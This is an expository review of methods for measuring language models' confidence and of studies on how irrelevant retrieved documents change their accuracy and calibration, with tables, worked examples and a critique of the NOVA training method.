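In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) measured verbalized confidence by asking models for their best guess and the probability that it is correct. Other studies have since reused their prompt. The model gives both answers in one reply, so the method takes only one request and works with any model whose replies the researcher can read. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with half the expected calibration error.

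The answer and the rating can also come from separate calls. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first collect an answer, then show the model the question with this "proposed answer" and ask for a confidence from 0 to 100, which they divide by 100. In a second version, the model must analyze the question step by step before giving the number, which takes more compute because the model writes more.

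Some replies contain no readable number. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) counts each one as a wrong answer with 100% confidence, while other studies drop them or ask again. This choice affects the measured calibration if long contexts make models miss the required format more often. Suppose the calibration gap stays at 5 points among readable replies while the share of unreadable ones rises from 1% to 5%. Under that paper's rule, the overall gap grows from about 6 to about 10 points.

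### Probabilities of the answer itself

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look at the point where the model is about to write a letter and compare the probabilities of the allowed letters. These rarely add up to 1, because the model could also start with some other word. The usual solution is to divide each option's probability by the total for all the options:

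normalized p(y) = p(y) / Σ p(y′), summed over the options y′

If option A has a probability of 0.24 and all four options together have 0.60, A's normalized probability is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. Now suppose that a long document makes the model more inclined to begin with a phrase such as "Based on the text":

| Next token | Probability before | Normalized | Probability after | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
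| A | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | – |

The raw probability of A has halved, but only because the model is less likely to start with a letter. The normalized score correctly stays the same. However, normalizing can also hide a problem, since a score based on 3% of the model's probability looks the same as one based on 97%. Researchers should therefore report the options' total probability as well.

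Free-text answers have no fixed list of options. The usual score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. For an answer of K tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_K:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.216^(1/3) = 0.60, the geometric mean. This score reflects how likely the model is to write those exact words, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that give Lincoln's birth year as 1809, but split it between "1809" and "February 12, 1809", which lowers the score of each.

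### Asking whether the answer is true, or settled

P(True) measures a model's confidence in its answer with a multiple-choice question. The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The model first proposes an answer to a question. In a second call, it is given the question and that answer and has to choose between "A. True" and "B. False". Its confidence is the probability it gives to A. The researchers found that models evaluated an answer better after seeing many of their own attempts at the same question.

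Zhang and colleagues introduced P(Sufficient), which works the same way except that the model must answer whether the information provided is enough, by itself, to establish that the proposed answer is the only correct one. The model should choose "no" if the information leaves other answers open, even if the proposed answer is probably right.

### Counting repeated answers

Self-consistency needs no probabilities from the model. The researcher asks the same question m times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and calculates the share of replies that match the answer being scored:

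confidence = (number of matching replies) / m

Zhang and colleagues use 20 replies. If the true share is 0.80, an estimate from 20 replies has a standard error of about 0.09, so a rise of six points on one question could easily be noise, and the researcher has to average over many questions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation when contexts are long. If the documents come to 50,000 tokens, the model has to process a million tokens to give 20 replies, unless the service can reuse its earlier work. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used only three repeats, which restricts the score to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

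| Instrument | Calls per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, together with the answer | 1 | Text |
| Verbalized, for a proposed answer | 2, the second longer with reasoning | Text |
| Normalized option probabilities | 1 | Token probabilities |
| P(True) or P(Sufficient) | 2 | Token probabilities |
| Self-consistency | The answer plus about 20 repeats | Text |

### Round numbers and ceilings

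Models use very few of the numbers on a confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 when answering questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

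Small changes in a model's confidence are hard to measure from the number it outputs. A model that outputs 95 whenever its underlying confidence is fairly high may keep outputting 95 after that confidence has changed, and then jump to 100.

The ceiling at 100 also biases the average. Suppose irrelevant documents would raise every one of Gemini's reports by six points if there were no ceiling. The 68.4% of reports already at 100 cannot rise, so the mean goes up by at most 1.9 points. Reports at 100 can still fall, so if the added text only made the reports noisier, the average would drop as if the text had lowered the model's confidence.

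Changing the scale helps only a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20, but when they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, models' scores still clustered near the top. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reads the probability of every percentage the model could write, from 0% to 100%, which requires access to token probabilities. If a model's chance of writing 100% rises from 30% to 45%, and it otherwise writes 95%, its most likely reply is still 95%, but the average over its possible replies rises from 96.5% to 97.25%.

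### Hearsay, facts and beliefs already at 100%

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) studied how a ceiling and the wording of new information affect changes in stated probability. Each item had an image caption, a statement about the scene, and two additional sentences, one that made the statement more likely and one that made it less likely. In separate calls, models gave the probability that the statement was true with the caption alone and after each added sentence. The prompt introduced the added sentence either as something else the model had learned or with "Someone said that".

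Jhang also compared asking a model for a single probability with asking it for five estimates, with weights that sum to 1, and taking their weighted mean. In an example from a follow-up study, a model judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, close to the 2% the model gave when asked for one number.

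The main experiment covered 15 combinations of model and settings. The table shows the first three, with Qwen3 and OLMo-2 tested on 240 items and gpt-6.1-sol on 120.

| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports within 5 points of 0% or 100%, one estimate | 29.6% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| The same, five estimates | 4.3% | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Mean movement in the correct direction, one estimate | 18.6 points | 20.0 points | 25.3 points |
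| The same, five estimates | 10.7 points | 6.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Reduction in movement with "Someone said that", one estimate | 2.0 points | 4.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Mean difference between two identical calls, one estimate | 9.6 points | 7.7 points | 2.3 points |

If a model already reports 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise its answer, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the evidence influenced it. Asking for five estimates instead of one moved many answers away from the ends of the scale, but it also made the smaller models less responsive to real evidence. When asked for one estimate, OLMo-2 kept the same answer after 29% of the added sentences. When asked for five, it almost always changed its answer, but the share of changes in the wrong direction rose from about 17% to 40%, so fewer extreme answers do not indicate better judgment. In the follow-up, *Multi-Estimate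 Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), asking for weights along with the estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems whose answers can be calculated.

Adding "Someone said that" before the new information reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. A smaller change could be reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence than an established fact. The dataset can't settle this because it gives only the correct direction of each change, not its size. But models also moved in the wrong direction more often. One item about two college football players added that the players were all 10 years old. One Gemma model lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this as fact, and raised it to 100% when the prompt attributed it to someone. Jhang suggests that the models may have learned that people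 sometimes say "someone said" to signal doubt. An experimenter who adds documents to a prompt therefore needs to introduce them in the same way every time.

The last row of the table shows that the two smaller models changed their reported confidence by 8 to 10 points when asked exactly the same thing twice. That is more than most effects of irrelevant text that an experimenter might hope to detect, so relying on single answers can be misleading.

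### The same answer under different prompts

Token probabilities also depend on wording that has nothing to do with the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested each of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model answered every question once and stated its confidence. The researchers then kept the answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and calculated the answer's token score after different prompts.

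After nothing more than the question and the word "Answer:", the mean token score was 0.149. After the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability, it was 0.732. To find out which words mattered, Kim and Kang built up the prompt in stages, always with the answer following the word "Guess:":

| Prompt before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
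| The question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| With the rest of the format, but no request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| The full prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to be brief raised the token score by 0.35, even though it contains no evidence about any of the questions. This is probably because without it a model can answer in a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable even when the model is sure of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking of answers (AUROC) also improved.

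Changing the prompt reversed which method did better on average, stated confidence or the token score. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.702, higher than the token score after the bare question (0.568) but lower than the token score after the full prompt (0.757). Counting only clear reversals, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. The token score's mean ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the full prompt (0.308), although the score went from being too low in 18 combinations to being too high in all 20.

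Kim and Kang's results show that a rise in token-level confidence after a change of context is weak evidence that the model has become more certain. They did not add documents, so their results do not show how retrieval affects token scores, but a document could have a similar effect to an instruction, for instance by making the model more likely to answer briefly. Fixed answer options reduce this problem somewhat. When the models chose among lettered answers, changing the prompt shifted the ECE comparison by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but by 0.15 and 0.34 for the fifth on the two question sets tested.

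Verbalized confidence is also sensitive to wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that it varied more when researchers reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for an answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship to the models' token probabilities. If a confident tone in a document has the same effect, an irrelevant article written in that tone could raise stated confidence more than a dry one.

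### Changes in answer format and reasoning

Added text can also change the form of the answer. Given encyclopedia articles, a model might write "Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president" where it would otherwise have written "Lincoln". Its token score is then computed from a different string of words, and self-consistency falls if the program that compares replies treats the two as different answers. Measured accuracy also depends on how strictly answers are graded. When Kim and Kang required an exact match instead of accepting answers that contained the correct one, accuracy on three of their question sets fell from 0.493 to 0.387 for the same answers. If added documents make answers longer, strict grading could therefore widen the calibration gap by itself.

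Reasoning before the answer can also affect the confidence a model reports, because the model predicts that number from everything in its context, including what it has just written. The number may be lower if the model has written that none of the documents mention the answer, and higher if it has written that it consulted several sources. Requiring reasoning can also change the level of confidence by itself. In Jhang's experiments with two small OpenAI models, two to four sentences of reasoning lowered the average probability by about 2 points and reduced the share of extreme reports. The models also became better at distinguishing sentences that supported a statement from those that weakened it.

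Token probabilities become hard to interpret once the model has written out its conclusion, because it may be copying that conclusion. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the two models, appeared to draft its numbers in prose and then repeat them in the required format in 76% of the calls that asked for five weighted estimates. The token probabilities of the repeated numbers were close to 1, but they don't measure the model's confidence in the underlying judgment.

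### The current answer, a fixed answer and sufficient evidence

Most studies measure a model's confidence in whatever answer it currently gives. If added text changes the answer, the scores before and after refer to different answers. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three options, and 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 with an irrelevant document in the prompt. Its answer switches from the first option to the second, so the measured confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.45 even though its confidence in the first option has fallen to 0.30.

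Average confidence in the current answer can rise even when the added text has no consistent effect. Suppose a model gives two options a probability of 0.50 each, and irrelevant documents randomly raise or lower the first option's probability by 0.10. The model picks whichever option is more probable, so its confidence in its answer is always 0.60, while its confidence in the first option still averages 0.50. The increase from 0.50 to 0.60 is a real error because the documents contain no evidence, but it comes from random variation rather than a tendency to become more confident as context is added.

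Tracking confidence in a fixed answer separates changes in support for that answer from changes in the model's guess. Zhang and colleagues measured whether confidence rose as a model received more hints about a secret city, on a scale where 1 means it rose at every step and 0 means no trend. For Llama 3.1 70B, confidence measured by self-consistency scored 0.03 for the model's current guess but 0.63 for the correct city. The current guess could change from turn to turn, so confidence in it showed almost no trend even as the correct answer gained support.

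When confidence is measured on a fixed answer, the answer's wording and apparent source have to stay the same as documents are added. On one question set, Kim and Kang found that stated confidence in a correct answer differed by 11 points on average between two accepted ways of writing it. A correct answer received only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs the two received the same number. They also cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

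Sufficiency is a property of the evidence, so it can differ sharply from confidence in either kind of answer. For example, a model asked when Lincoln was born and given only a soup recipe may justifiably assign 1809 a probability close to one, because it learned the date in training. P(Sufficient) should still be close to zero, because the recipe doesn't contain the date.

The reverse problem arises when a model knows only what it has been told. If the hints in a guessing game fit four cities equally well, the model's confidence in any one of them should be 0.25, but its P(Sufficient) should again be zero. Zhang and colleagues compare P(Sufficient) with accuracy. Across many such games, that comparison would make a model that judged sufficiency perfectly seem underconfident by 25 points. The proper comparison is with whether the hints leave only one possible answer.

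## What irrelevant documents do to accuracy and confidence

Irrelevant documents usually make language models less accurate, but their effect on confidence varies between studies. Stated confidence rose in one study and mostly fell in another. In two others, the result depended on the model or on how the researchers measured confidence. The studies also differ in whether the model had a gold document alongside the irrelevant ones, which explains part of the variation.

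The models in these studies came out between 2023 and January 2025, and the open ones have between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the effects may differ for them.

### Irrelevant passages next to a gold document

Liu and colleagues tested models against their noise-invariance rule by giving them a question with either the gold passage alone or the gold passage and two others. The two added passages were both irrelevant, both on topic but without the answer, or both supporting a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, each about as long as the gold passage. The model being tested reasoned step by step, then stated an answer and its confidence.

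The study covers four open models: Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024), and two that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek made these two by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The results for each kind of passage are only for the two Llama-based models. The table averages these results over four question sets (2,550 questions in total) and, for the mixed contexts, over three positions of the gold passage.

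| Context | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek's Llama 8B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two topical passages | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two contradicting passages | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Contradicting passages did by far the most damage. The rises of 31.6% and 35.1% that the paper reports for them must be percentage points, since ECE went from about 0.1 to more than 0.4. Irrelevant passages clearly worsened Llama's calibration on all four question sets, wherever the gold passage was placed. The effect on DeepSeek's model was much weaker, with ECE rising by 0.013, while the margin of error for a single set of 800 questions is about 0.035. All of its drop in AUROC came from Bamboogle, a set of only 150 questions. On the other three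 sets combined, its AUROC was 0.62 with or without irrelevant passages.

Liu and colleagues also found that average confidence rose when they added irrelevant or topical passages, and concluded that models derive "false certainty even from completely irrelevant passages". They show the rise in a chart without giving numbers, but its maximum size can be estimated from the ECE figures. If both models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, and irrelevant text did not make them more accurate, then it raised average confidence by at most about 7 points for Llama and 1 point for DeepSeek's model. If accuracy fell, the rise was smaller.

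A uniform rise in confidence also can't explain Llama's drop in AUROC, because it would leave the ranking of answers unchanged. Irrelevant text may have pushed more answers up to 100% confidence, where right and wrong answers tie, or it may have caused errors on questions where Llama remained confident.

Another problem with the design is that irrelevance, length and the number of passages all change together, because the mixed contexts contain three passages and the gold context only one. The irrelevant and topical conditions have the same length, and their results are similar, with irrelevant text slightly worse for Llama and slightly better for DeepSeek's model. One would expect this if length mattered more than content, but proving it would take a control with the same length, such as one padded with neutral text.

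There is also some doubt about what the irrelevant passages contained. The prompt labelled as the one for irrelevant passages in the paper's appendix asks for passages that support the correct answer. If the researchers had used this prompt, they would have been testing redundant documents instead. The label is probably a mistake, since an example elsewhere in the paper pairs a question about the Paris climate agreement with a passage on sourdough bread. Llama's ECE was also 0.273 with three irrelevant passages and no gold one, much worse than with the gold passage. Passages that supported the answer should not have had this effect.

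### Medical questions and token-level confidence

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found little sign of such a rise. They tested nine models on 2,206 four-option medical questions and measured confidence as the normalized probability of the model's preferred option. Each model answered with no documents, with an explanation of the correct answer, with that explanation plus two documents from unrelated questions, and with only three unrelated documents.

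Four of the nine models could not use documents in this format. Llama 3.1 70B answered 59% of questions correctly without documents but only 21%, which is below chance, when given a document containing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B (both 2024) and the medical model PMC-Llama 13B (2023) scored between 23% and 33% with such a document. These four models' confidence is weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant text, because they didn't benefit from relevant text either.

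The other five models are Llama 2 70B, the medical model Meditron 70B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen2.5 models. The first two are from 2023 and the rest are from 2024. The table gives their accuracy and mean confidence, in percent, when the documents come before the question. Ozaki and colleagues report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and the means here combine the two.

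| Model | No documents | Answer document | Answer and two unrelated | Three unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 38 / 40 | 73 / 50 | 75 / 51 | 32 / 39 |
| Meditron 70B | 36 / 41 | 68 / 50 | 54 / 52 | 36 / 44 |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 52 / 57 | 86 / 96 | 85 / 96 | 52 / 85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49 / 61 | 89 / 81 | 88 / 80 | 47 / 59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 / 63 | 90 / 81 | 86 / 78 | 46 / 66 |

Adding two unrelated documents to the one containing the answer changed confidence by between −3 and +2 points. When the documents came after the answer options instead, Llama 2, Meditron, Phi-3.5 and the smaller Qwen lost 3 to 6 points of confidence. Accuracy usually fell as well, by 29 points for Meditron. So when the document containing the answer was present, these models did not generally become more confident when given more text.

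Meditron's results also show why calibration error is misleading by itself. With the answer document alone, its accuracy was 68% and its confidence was 50%. Adding two unrelated documents lowered its accuracy to 54% and left its confidence about the same. Its calibration error therefore fell from 17.7 to 7.7 points, although the only real change was that its answers became less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of added text more widely, giving models one gold document with either nine or nineteen others. They used 2024 models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 for English questions and Qwen2.5 for Chinese ones. The added documents, which they call irrelevant, were chosen to resemble the question in wording and meaning but did not contain the answer.

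Increasing the context from ten documents to twenty by adding irrelevant ones barely changed the Brier score of self-consistency, which went from 0.026 to 0.028 in English and from 0.078 to 0.075 in Chinese. This is evidence that confidence doesn't keep drifting as more are added, at least in that range. Testing whether the first nine irrelevant documents had an effect would require a comparison with the gold document alone.

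Surprisingly, when the model gave its answer and its confidence in one reply in English, the Brier score fell from 0.208 with nine added documents to 0.042 with nineteen. If nearly all its answers were right in both cases, as the low Brier scores for self-consistency suggest, its stated confidence rose from about 54% to about 80%. The ten extra irrelevant documents would then have made the model much more confident, which counted as better calibration because it had been underconfident. But the Chinese score (0.119 to 0.124) and the English scores from prompts that asked for five guesses barely changed. Other explanations are possible, such as replies in the wrong format.

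### Irrelevant documents on their own

Without a gold document, stated confidence usually falls. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) replaced each question's supporting evidence with the evidence for a different question from the same set. The questions came from SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems, for which the "evidence" is a worked solution). They tested the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the size of either model. In each cell, the first number is without evidence and the second is with irrelevant evidence.

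| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.851, 0.714 | 0.670, 0.530 | 0.180, 0.262 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.827, 0.690 | 0.846, 0.698 | 0.035, 0.125 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.740, 0.765 | 0.078, 0.066 | 0.662, 0.699 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.925, 0.861 | 0.730, 0.700 | 0.195, 0.171 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.915, 0.878 | 0.940, 0.935 | 0.037, 0.063 |
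| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.924, 0.890 | 0.240, 0.195 | 0.684, 0.705 |

Accuracy fell in all six cases and confidence in five. The GPT-4o tests used only 200 questions each, so a drop from 0.940 to 0.935 is a difference of one correct answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models are distracted by irrelevant text and violate the Bayesian rule that it should change nothing.

For GPT-3.5, though, confidence and accuracy fell by nearly the same amount. On the science questions both dropped 14 points, so the model's calibration gap stayed at 18 points. This still breaks the rule, which requires both numbers to stay the same. Its ECE also rose by 8 points. Since the average gap did not change, the extra error must come from the model being too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others.

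The effect also depended on how irrelevant the text was. When Kim and colleagues took the text from another field, for example by pairing science questions with solutions to arithmetic problems, confidence, accuracy and ECE all moved back toward their values when the model was given no evidence. A passage about the wrong scientific topic apparently affects a model more than one from an obviously different field. The model isn't told that the passages were swapped at random, so it may treat a science passage that fails to answer a science question as a sign that a search failed, and become less confident.

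The NOVA data may show the same drop. With no passages, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.64 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 0.80 on Bamboogle. With three irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.23 on both. Irrelevant text can't supply missing facts, so the most likely reason is that Llama stated lower confidence. The comparison is rough, because the runs without passages used a plain prompt and the others probably asked for step-by-step reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues changed the prompt in the same way with real search results, Llama's ECE on Bamboogle fell only from 0.67 to 0.57, so the prompt probably doesn't fully explain the difference. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, ECE rose instead, from 0.20 to 0.35.

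Token-level confidence did not fall in the same way. In the medical experiment, three unrelated documents changed it by between −2 and +4 points for four of the five models that could use documents. The exception was Phi-3.5, whose confidence rose from 57% to 85% while its accuracy stayed at 52%. This is the clearest case of confidence inflation in any of these studies, and it conflicts with Ozaki and colleagues' summary, which presents Phi as a model that can distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Phi was more confident with the answer document (96%) than with unrelated ones, but unrelated documents alone produced most of the increase over no documents.

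Qwen2.5 72B also became worse calibrated, but mostly because its accuracy fell from 60% to 46%. Its confidence rose by only 3 points. Both models ended up badly overconfident, by 33 and 20 points respectively, and their calibration error alone would not reveal that the causes differed.

### Refusals and the answers that remain

Zhou and colleagues also gave their models ten documents that were on topic but didn't contain the answer, with no gold document. Whether calibration improved or worsened depended on the measure. The table gives Brier scores. The researchers sampled 16 replies to measure self-consistency. The entropy score uses the same replies and ranges from 0, when the different answers are equally common, to 1, when all the replies agree.

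| Confidence measure | English, no documents | English, ten documents | Chinese, no documents | Chinese, ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the same reply as the answer | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.477 | 0.441 |
| Stated in a separate turn | 0.339 | 0.190 | 0.448 | 0.338 |
| Self-consistency | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.250 | 0.261 |
| Entropy of the replies | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.253 | 0.256 |

In English, the same documents cut the Brier score for one kind of stated confidence by more than two-thirds, but more than doubled the Brier score for the entropy measure. Two other versions of stated confidence, where the prompt asked for several guesses, also improved in both languages.

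These scores leave out every question the model refused to answer. Zhou and colleagues reason that a refusal contains no answer whose confidence they could score. But the documents greatly changed how often models refused, so the scores with and without documents cover different sets of questions.

When refusal rates differ, a change in the Brier score of answered questions is weak evidence about confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 50 right, for a Brier score of 0.41. If irrelevant documents make it refuse 45 of the questions it would have got wrong, and nothing else changes, the score of the remaining 55 answers is 0.08, although the model's confidence in each of them is the same. If it instead refuses 45 of the questions it would have got right, the score rises to 0.74.

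The detailed results for Qwen2.5 7B show how large the shift was:

| Context | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Ten documents without the answer | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| One gold document and nine others | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues call it over-refusal when a model declines a question it can answer correctly without documents. With the ten documents, Qwen refused 35.5% of the questions it knew. The published figures imply that it refused about 37% of those it did not know, so whether it refused barely depended on whether it knew the answer. A failed search can justify some doubt, but it should be greater for facts the model doesn't know than for facts it does.

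Measured calibration depends on whether refusals are counted. With refusals excluded, the score for self-consistency on the Chinese questions barely worsened, from 0.250 to 0.261. Qwen's overall Brier score, which is meant to include refusals, rose from 0.245 to 0.325, but fell to 0.079 with a gold document.

Zhou and colleagues also sorted questions by how often the model answered them correctly on its own. With the ten useless documents, accuracy fell on the questions it knew well and rose on those it knew poorly. They take the rise to mean that noise can have unexpected benefits, but some of it is probably regression to the mean. If a model got a question wrong on every try, its accuracy on that question can only stay the same or rise.

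### Why the directions differ

The table below summarizes the four studies. For the medical questions, it gives the results with documents before the question.

| Study | Added text | Gold document | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Stated | Confidence rose |
| Ozaki and colleagues | Documents for other questions | Yes | Token-level | −3 to +2 points |
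| Ozaki and colleagues | Documents for other questions | No | Token-level | −2 to +4 points; +28 for Phi-3.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Evidence for other questions | No | Stated | Fell in five of six cases |
| Zhou and colleagues | Similar documents found by search | No | Stated | Brier score improved |
| Zhou and colleagues | Similar documents found by search | No | Repeated replies | Brier score mostly worsened |

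Whether a gold document is present explains the results for stated confidence fairly well. Confidence rose when irrelevant passages accompanied the answer and fell when they replaced it. This is plausible, since a model that has found the answer may treat the other passages as further support, while a model that hasn't can detect that evidence is missing. The explanation fails for token-level confidence. The medical study tested the same models with and without a gold document, and the large rise in Phi-3.5's confidence occurred without one.

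The effect depends just as much on how confidence is measured. Zhou and colleagues used the same documents throughout and got opposite results from stated confidence and from repeated replies. Kim and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant evidence lowered stated and token-level confidence but not confidence from repeated sampling. A likely reason is that a model can make the same guess every time but still give it low confidence because the documents don't support it. If one of the documents contains a misleading name, all 16 replies may pick it, and self-consistency will be high even though the model would report low confidence if asked.

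Refusals could produce some of the same pattern. If a model replies "the passage does not say" with a confidence near zero, the reply is scored as wrong but well calibrated. If irrelevant passages lead to many such replies, average stated confidence and accuracy both fall. This would fit the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama's low ECE with three irrelevant passages. It could not explain the medical results, because those models had to pick one of four options.

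Size is a less convincing explanation. Phi-3.5, the smallest model that could use the medical documents, had by far the largest rise in confidence, but larger models did not consistently show smaller rises. Three unrelated documents slightly lowered the confidence of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen but raised that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, which also lost much more accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence fell less than GPT-3.5's on science (6 points versus 14) and trivia (4 points versus 14), but GPT-4o is newer as well as more capable.

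How researchers made the irrelevant text may also matter, though only Kim and colleagues tested this directly, by taking text from another field. Across studies, the added text ranges from sourdough recipes to documents that were chosen for their similarity to the question and can suggest wrong answers.

In practice, the alternative to noisy documents is often no documents. Liu and colleagues gave four models three passages from a real search and found poor calibration, with an average ECE above 0.4 for every model. All four were even worse calibrated without retrieval. Llama's average ECE was 0.54 without passages and 0.46 with passages from a keyword search. Noise reduces the calibration benefit of retrieval, but did not eliminate it in this experiment.

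### Training models to ignore noise

Liu and colleagues tried to correct these errors with a training method called NOVA. It combines noise invariance with the rules that the model should answer from its own knowledge when passages contradict each other and when no passage helps. The rule for unhelpful passages is debatable, because a search that finds nothing can itself be evidence. The researchers defend the rule for contradictions as a cautious choice that improves calibration, and accept that it will sometimes discard a correct passage.

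To create training examples, the researchers gave each model a mixture of gold and noisy passages and had it produce 16 responses to each question. In each response, the model had to classify every passage, apply the rules, and give an answer and a confidence. This produced 96,000 responses per model. An automatic filter removed responses that had an unreadable format, classified a passage wrongly or didn't mention the rules, then kept the one with the lowest Brier score for each question. After some balancing between kinds of context, 1,945 examples remained, about 2% of the 96,000, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own examples.

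Choosing examples by lowest Brier score is an odd way to teach calibration. If a model answers a question correctly in half of its responses, its calibrated confidence is 50%. But the filter ranks a correct response with 100% confidence highest, because its Brier score is zero. The examples therefore train the model to match its confidence to whether a single response was correct, rather than to how often it answers correctly.

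The training still improved calibration. The table gives ECE and AUROC, averaged over four question sets with noisy passages. The middle column is for the model with the three rules in its prompt but no additional training.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Rules and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
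| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

Much of the drop in ECE must come from lower confidence, because accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points for three of the models and fell by about 5 for Llama. If Llama was overconfident at nearly every level before training, its mean confidence must have fallen by about 20 points to account for the improvement. Telling the models the rules also lowered ECE for all four, but it lowered AUROC for three of them, so their confidence became lower and less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

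For some models, training did more than lower confidence. AUROC rose for all four, which a uniform cut in confidence could not have caused. The models also became better at judging which passages were useful, by about 10% for the Llama and Qwen models and 5% for DeepSeek's two. The benefit was uneven when Liu and colleagues used passages from a real search program instead of written ones. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.812. The AUROC of DeepSeek's Llama barely changed, from 0.684 to 0.685, while its ECE fell from 0.429 to 0.286, so training seems to have only lowered its confidence.

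One of the paper's examples shows how calibration can improve even when a model uses the evidence no better. The question asks which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The gold passage gives the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two other passages name different planets. Before training, Llama gave one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the contradiction, discarded all three passages as the rules require, and gave a made-up planet, Xenon Prime, with 10% confidence. Both answers were wrong, but the lower confidence improved its Brier score from 0.64 to 0.01.

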